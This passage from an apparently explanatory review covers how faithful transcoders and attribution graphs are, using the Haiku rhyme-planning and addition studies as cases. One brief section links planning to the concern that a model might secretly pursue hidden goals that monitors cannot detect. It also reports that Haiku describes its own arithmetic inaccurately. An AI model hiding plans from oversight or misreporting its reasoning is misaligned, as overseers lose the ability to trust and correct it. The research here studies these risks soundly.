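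The adapted model also differs from the original when run without the SAE. For Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU was 70.0% before adaptation and 68.8% after. The difference is small, but an explanation of the adapted model may not apply to the original. Chen and colleagues say they haven't yet shown that their method helps find more faithful circuits. Testing a circuit from the adapted model on the original weights would directly check whether it applies to the original model.

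### Skip transcoders

With few active features, a transcoder responds to changes in only a few directions of its input. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a linear path beside the sparse features:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

This is called a *skip transcoder*. It is still trained on the squared error of the MLP's output, not on KL, so its better predictions come from its design. The table shows how much splicing in one substitute raised the language model's cross-entropy.

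| Original model | Active features | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49% | not tested | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50% | not tested | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60% | not tested | 0.53% |

Only the two Pythia-160M rows isolate the effect of the linear path, because the other rows have no ordinary transcoder for comparison. In those two rows, the path reduced the damage by 41% and 60%. The features of transcoders with the path scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features on automated interpretability tests, but those tests don't cover the path itself.

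A linear path can approximate much of a nonlinear computation. For example, if a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $x$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the line $0.25 + 0.5x$ explains 80% of the variance in its output. If the transcoder has no active feature available for this neuron, the linear path can still supply most of the neuron's contribution. But it gets the mechanism wrong, because the line has a slope of 0.5 everywhere, while the neuron has a slope of 0 below zero and 1 above it. A researcher looking only at the features would also see no sign of the neuron in this case.

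Paulo and colleagues don't report how much of the output comes from the linear path and leave its analysis to future work. They believe that with this path, the features don't have to reproduce a linear map and can capture the rest of the MLP's computation. They suggest comparing the path with the best linear approximation of the MLP. Another simple check would be to remove the features and measure how much output fidelity remains.

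They expect circuit analysis to work as before, because methods for tracing influence can already handle linear connections. Influence through the linear path can indeed be traced. An earlier feature with writing direction $w_i$ influences a later one with reading direction $r_j$ by $z_i\,(r_j \cdot W_{\text{skip}} w_i)$. But a traceable connection isn't necessarily interpretable. The replacement score of an attribution graph would count influence through the linear path as explained, since it leads back to the embeddings, even if nobody understood what $W_{\text{skip}}$ does.

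Paulo and colleagues note that adding the identity matrix to $W_{\text{skip}}$ turns a skip transcoder into a substitute for the residual stream after the MLP. In this extreme case, the linear path carries the entire incoming stream, so the substitute could have a low prediction loss even with very poor features.

### Whether better prediction means a better explanation

Braun and colleagues considered the objection, known as Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it. They replied that researchers should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, so training should aim at this directly. An explanation that predicts the wrong output has certainly left something out. But their output-only SAE matched the ordinary SAE's loss while producing much less accurate activations in later layers. A low KL is also weaker evidence of faithfulness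 once training has optimized it, so researchers need tests that training didn't include.

Average KL can also improve while a particular behaviour gets worse. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares a new kind of SAE with an ordinary one in three pairs on GPT-2. In every pair, the new SAE had 1 to 3% lower KL on ordinary text but was less accurate on the logit difference between a correct and an incorrect name, the sort of quantity that circuit studies try to explain. Braun and colleagues' test of end-to-end SAEs on subject–verb agreement was inconclusive.

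Training many substitutes together on their final output also risks letting their errors cancel out. Suppose the original model's first layer outputs 2 and its second layer doubles this to 4. If the first substitute outputs 1 and the second multiplies by 4, the final output is correct even though both substitutes are wrong. Jacobian matching would penalize the second substitute's slope, but KL divergence on the final output wouldn't.

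*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) adds a *bridging loss* to discourage this. At each layer, training passes the substitutes' activations through the remaining original layers and the original activations through the remaining substitutes, and penalizes the KL divergence in both cases. In the example, the original second layer would receive 1 and output 2, which exposes the error.

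They tested the method on a reasoning model with 28 layers. Each transcoder learned only how fine-tuning had changed an MLP:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{before}}(x) + \mathrm{TC}(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{after}}(x)$$

With an average of 10 active features per layer, the combination matched the fine-tuned model's top token at 90.8% of positions. The older MLPs without transcoders already matched it at 71.5%, so much of this agreement comes from parts that the features don't explain.

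When Hu and colleagues left out the bridging loss, the activations still stayed close to the original model's, but KL rose substantially when only some of the layers were replaced. With the bridging loss, replacing some layers always did less harm than replacing them all. This held even when they replaced a single layer and kept the original layers on both sides, which training had not included. They conclude that each substitute approximates its own layer and doesn't depend on later ones to correct its errors.

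In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead split the model's own weight matrices into simple parts that sum to the original weights. They train the parts so that removing any that a given input doesn't need preserves the output, even when an adversarial search chooses which of them to remove. They report that this method was more robust than end-to-end training on a language model with 67 million parameters when test conditions differed from training conditions. They were comparing their own method with alternatives on a small model, so the advantage may not carry over to larger ones. Robustness still matters because a substitute that predicts well only under its training conditions may depend on the errors of the other substitutes around it, and a low KL under those conditions doesn't rule this out.

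## From a circuit in the substitute to a claim about the original

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, but researchers usually want to explain the original. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, treating each graph as a hypothesis about Haiku. The argument from a graph to the original model has three premises.

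| Premise | Source of support |
|---|---|
| The graph correctly describes the local replacement model | Construction for the edges, human judgment for the labels |
| The local replacement model matches the original on this prompt | Construction, through the error terms |
| The original responds to relevant changes in the same way | Tests of a few changes, assumption for the rest |

If all three hold, the researcher concludes that the original uses the mechanism in the graph.

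The edges of the full graph are exact by construction, but people read a pruned graph whose features they have labelled and grouped themselves. When Ameisen and colleagues studied addition, they plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that some of their labels, based on ordinary text, were wrong. Few other tasks allow such a complete check. For example, they had thought that one feature represented a sum ending in 5, but it detected the addition of numbers ending in 6 and 9. With the wrong label, a reader would have mistaken a step where the model was still combining its inputs for a result.

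Error terms make the substitute match the original exactly on the prompt with any transcoder, so this match adds no evidence for a claim about the original. Most of the evidence therefore comes from how the original responds to changes. A graph implies an effect for every feature at every layer on every later feature, far more than the published tests check. Researchers usually assume that the untested effects also match those in the original.

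Even perfect agreement on one prompt might not extend to others. Lindsey and colleagues' review of circuit research calls attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

### Claims that need more and more support

Some claims depend on this argument much more than others. In one of the Haiku case studies, the model received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could choose the rhyming word early and write towards it, or choose it only at the end of the line. In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline token before the second line, although Lindsey and colleagues had expected a late choice. The table lists five claims one might make about such a case, starting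 with the easiest to support.

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| A feature predicts a behaviour | When the "rabbit" feature is active on the newline, the next line tends to end in "rabbit" | Correct predictions on new text |
| A direction affects the behaviour | Changing the original's activations along this direction changes the last word | An intervention on the original, with other directions as controls |
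| A named step lies between input and output | The first line's rhyme activates "rabbit", which then determines the last word | Interventions that change only this step |
| The circuit is complete | Nothing outside the graph matters much to the choice | The circuit produces the behaviour on its own |
| A mechanism is absent | The model never chooses the word at the last moment | Searches that would have found the mechanism anywhere in the model |

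A researcher can test whether a feature predicts a behaviour without any of the three premises, by reading the feature while the original runs normally. To test whether a direction matters, the researcher must intervene on the original, but the direction could come from a transcoder, a simple classifier or a guess. The structure of the graph matters only from the named step onwards.

One good way to test a named step is to swap its content. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than suppression alone, because damaging the model could make "Austin" less likely but would be unlikely to produce the new state's capital. The swap doesn't show that the circuit is complete,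 and Lindsey and colleagues concluded that Haiku also uses a shortcut.

Claims that a mechanism is absent are the weakest because they require ruling out every place it could be, whereas one good experiment can show that a mechanism exists. The transcoder may have no feature for the mechanism, or an error node may contain it. The mechanism may work by controlling where attention goes, which the graph treats as fixed. A CLT may also have skipped the step, as the conflicting graphs for the MIT licence suggest.

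### What the rhyme experiments support

The best-supported claim is that the "rabbit" direction affects the last word. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from another poem. They tried this at different tokens of the prompt, and the last word changed only when they intervened at the newline. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases (35 of 50, if every poem received both words).

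This shows that Haiku can use such a direction to steer a line towards a word, but not how often it does so without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. If the 25 poems were typical, injection must have worked in some poems where they would have found no such features. Suppressing an already active feature is better evidence of normal use, but the detailed suppression results they describe come from the carrot couplet. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the study for relying on a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders can't examine.

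The claim that Haiku writes towards its chosen word concerns a specific step, shown in a second graph for the word "like". There, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which led to "like a starving". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the wording changed to suit "habit". They also resampled whole lines and found that the sentence structure changed to fit the new ending. Their published examples vary in how well they support this. "Upon the meadow's verdant green" leads naturally to its last word, but "who tried to be helpful and green" could have ended in almost any adjective.

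In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen use a stricter test, in which a planned word must cause both its own appearance and earlier words that make it fit. They steered Qwen-3 models towards a new rhyme at the end of a couplet's first line, and the 14B model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words in the middle of the second line changed too. To test whether these words prepared for the rhyme, they removed the last word from the steered and original versions of that line and had the steered model complete each one. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the new wording hadn't made the rhyme more likely. A change in the middle of a line therefore isn't enough to show that a model is writing towards its ending.

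Hanna and Ameisen had clearer evidence on a simpler task, in which a model has to choose "a" or "an" before a word such as "accountant". Strengthening the "accountant" features made "an" more likely. The effect became much weaker when they froze all the other features, so much of it must pass through later features rather than come from the "accountant" features promoting "an" directly.

Lindsey and colleagues write that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, and that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiments also don't rule out that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme at the last moment. It may have done so in the poems without planned-word features, or the CLT may have lacked the relevant features.

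### When no plan appears

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the steering experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using public CLTs. When the models wrote a whole line, steering at the newline never clearly redirected the rhyme. With one CLT for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but steering had no lasting effect on the line's ending.

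The transcoders might have lacked the right features. Jacopin also chose features by the words they promote, and so could have missed a feature that represented a plan more abstractly. Jacopin therefore ran another test on Gemma 2 2B without a transcoder. Two poems differed only in the last word of the third line. Jacopin copied the residual stream at the following newline from one poem to the other, at every layer, and let the model write the fourth line. The line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without the copying, a difference that could easily be chance. The test was sensitive enough to detect a rate of about 1.4%.

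An earlier version of the paper concluded that these models improvise their rhymes. After reviewers objected, Jacopin wrote instead that the tests had "not recovered" a plan at the newline. The change was justified because a plan could be somewhere else. In the copying experiment, the receiving poem still contained the original last word of its third line, so later tokens could have taken the rhyme from there.

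Maar and colleagues found evidence for this route in other models. They steered 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by adding the average difference between activations for two groups of rhyming words. Steering on the last word of the first line worked in all 23, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. If Jacopin's models also rely on the last word, even a thorough search of the newline would miss this route.

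But steering on the last word doesn't by itself show planning. It may simply change which sound the model rhymes with, and the model may still not select a rhyme until the end of the next line. Maar and colleagues therefore took the second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the models supply a new final word. The models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words in the line had prepared for it. This seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen's result, but both could be true if models plan only the last few words. In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads responsible for most of the steering effect usually mattered only towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found features in larger Qwen-3 models that seemed to be involved in planning short phrases such as "in the night".

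A model's activations can also contain information about a coming rhyme without that information affecting the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes probes trained to detect a coming rhyme from a model's activations. In Gemma 3, the advantage of probes at the newline over probes at the first word of the new line grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. This supports a claim about predicting the rhyme from activations. But in Jacopin's experiment, the activations at the newline also differed between the two poems, and exchanging them had almost no effect on the rhyme. A probe might have detected that difference even though the model made little use of it there.

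### Finding errors and checking stated reasoning

The kind of claim matters when people want to act on a circuit. Mao and colleagues used transcoder features to find out whether an AI agent's wrong answer came from a failure to extract, store or use a fact. Their method identified the failed stage in 76.2% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a language model that judged the agent's written record and 67.4% for a probe trained on labelled examples.

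The method reads features without using the substitute to make the prediction. Mao and colleagues chose not to steer the agent with these circuits because amplifying them proved fragile. Their diagnostic therefore needs features that predict failures, and it could work even if the order of steps in the graphs were wrong. Its accuracy on real failures is better evidence of its value than the transcoders' fidelity is.

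Mao and colleagues also found no circuit for extracting facts or answering from memory in the 0.6B model, but they limit this claim to the MLP pathway they traced. This limit matters because the model still answered 34% of the questions correctly, so something in it must have produced those answers. The result can also depend on how many features the researchers remove. In the 8B model, the measured effect of the extraction circuit rose from 0.224 to 0.358 when they removed 100 features instead of 10. A weak effect may mean that many features each contribute to the task.

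Graphs can also help check a model's account of its own reasoning. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. But the graph shows separate paths for the last digit and the approximate total. The researchers concluded that Haiku has no insight into how it adds.

The intervention tests support the claim that Haiku uses the two paths, but the claim that it doesn't carry is an absence claim. One of the experiments, in which Haiku was completing a journal citation, doesn't settle whether it carries. Haiku had to add the volume number, 36, to 1959 to predict the year 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Carrying would also give 1998, because 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 both produce a 1 to carry.

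A test would be more useful if the two methods gave different answers. For 36 + 59, a researcher could replace the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 1 and 2. If Haiku adds by carrying, it would now have nothing to carry and should answer 83. If it combines a last digit of 3 with an approximate total of 92, it should answer 93.

Hanna and Ameisen connect planning to the concern that a model might secretly work towards its own goals. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, and recommend watching for it as models grow. A monitor for a known kind of plan needs only a feature that reliably predicts it, but current graphs can't show that a model has no hidden plan.

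### Hypotheses to test or explanations to trust

Some researchers value attribution graphs mainly as a source of hypotheses. Lindsey and colleagues argue in their review that mechanisms in language models are often too surprising to guess, so researchers need a way to look for them without deciding in advance what to expect. They can then test what they find with targeted experiments. In the rhyme study, for example, the researchers expected improvisation, but the graph led them to the newline. Once an intervention on the original model confirms a specific effect, that evidence holds even if the transcoder was wrong about other things.

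However, the graph also influences which experiments people run. If a transcoder misses a mechanism or replaces it with a shortcut, researchers may never think to test the real one. They also can't test an explanation on every input where they might later rely on it. For this reason, Olah sees unfaithful transcoders as a threat to the hope for explanations that people can deeply trust. A graph that helps researchers choose experiments may still be too inaccurate to predict what a model will do in a new situation.

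Intervention tests can also fail to identify a single mechanism, because more than one explanation can pass them. In Méloux and colleagues' tiny XOR networks, two different algorithms passed the same tests perfectly. The networks were small enough to check every case, so testing more inputs wouldn't have helped. Choosing between the algorithms would require another criterion, such as simplicity, and researchers may disagree about which criterion is right.

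Addition may be a similar case in real language models. The review cites evidence that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs instead contain lookup-table features, each of which responds to a particular combination of inputs. The review suggests that transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate features because their training preserves information but not geometry.

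Ameisen and colleagues show that the form of a transcoder makes some intermediate step necessary. If a feature reads two digits $a$ and $b$ through separate input features, its value before the nonlinearity is a sum $f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c$. Therefore

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4).$$

Suppose the feature is active whenever this value is positive. If it responds to 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature therefore also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, although neither equals 5. No single feature of this kind can detect a sum of 5 directly from the digits. A ReLU neuron has the same limitation, so the original model may well need an intermediate step too. But that limitation doesn't show that the step is a lookup table.

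A researcher who doesn't know which explanation of addition is right can still accept what the remaining explanations have in common. If suppressing a direction changes the last digit of Haiku's answer, any correct explanation has to include that effect, whether the model uses a helix or a table. The name of the step is less certain. To claim that the model uses a table and not a helix, researchers need an experiment in which the two would produce different results. Transcoders trained from different seeds can divide the same computation differently, so researchers could also check whether a claim holds in graphs from several transcoders before testing it on the original model.
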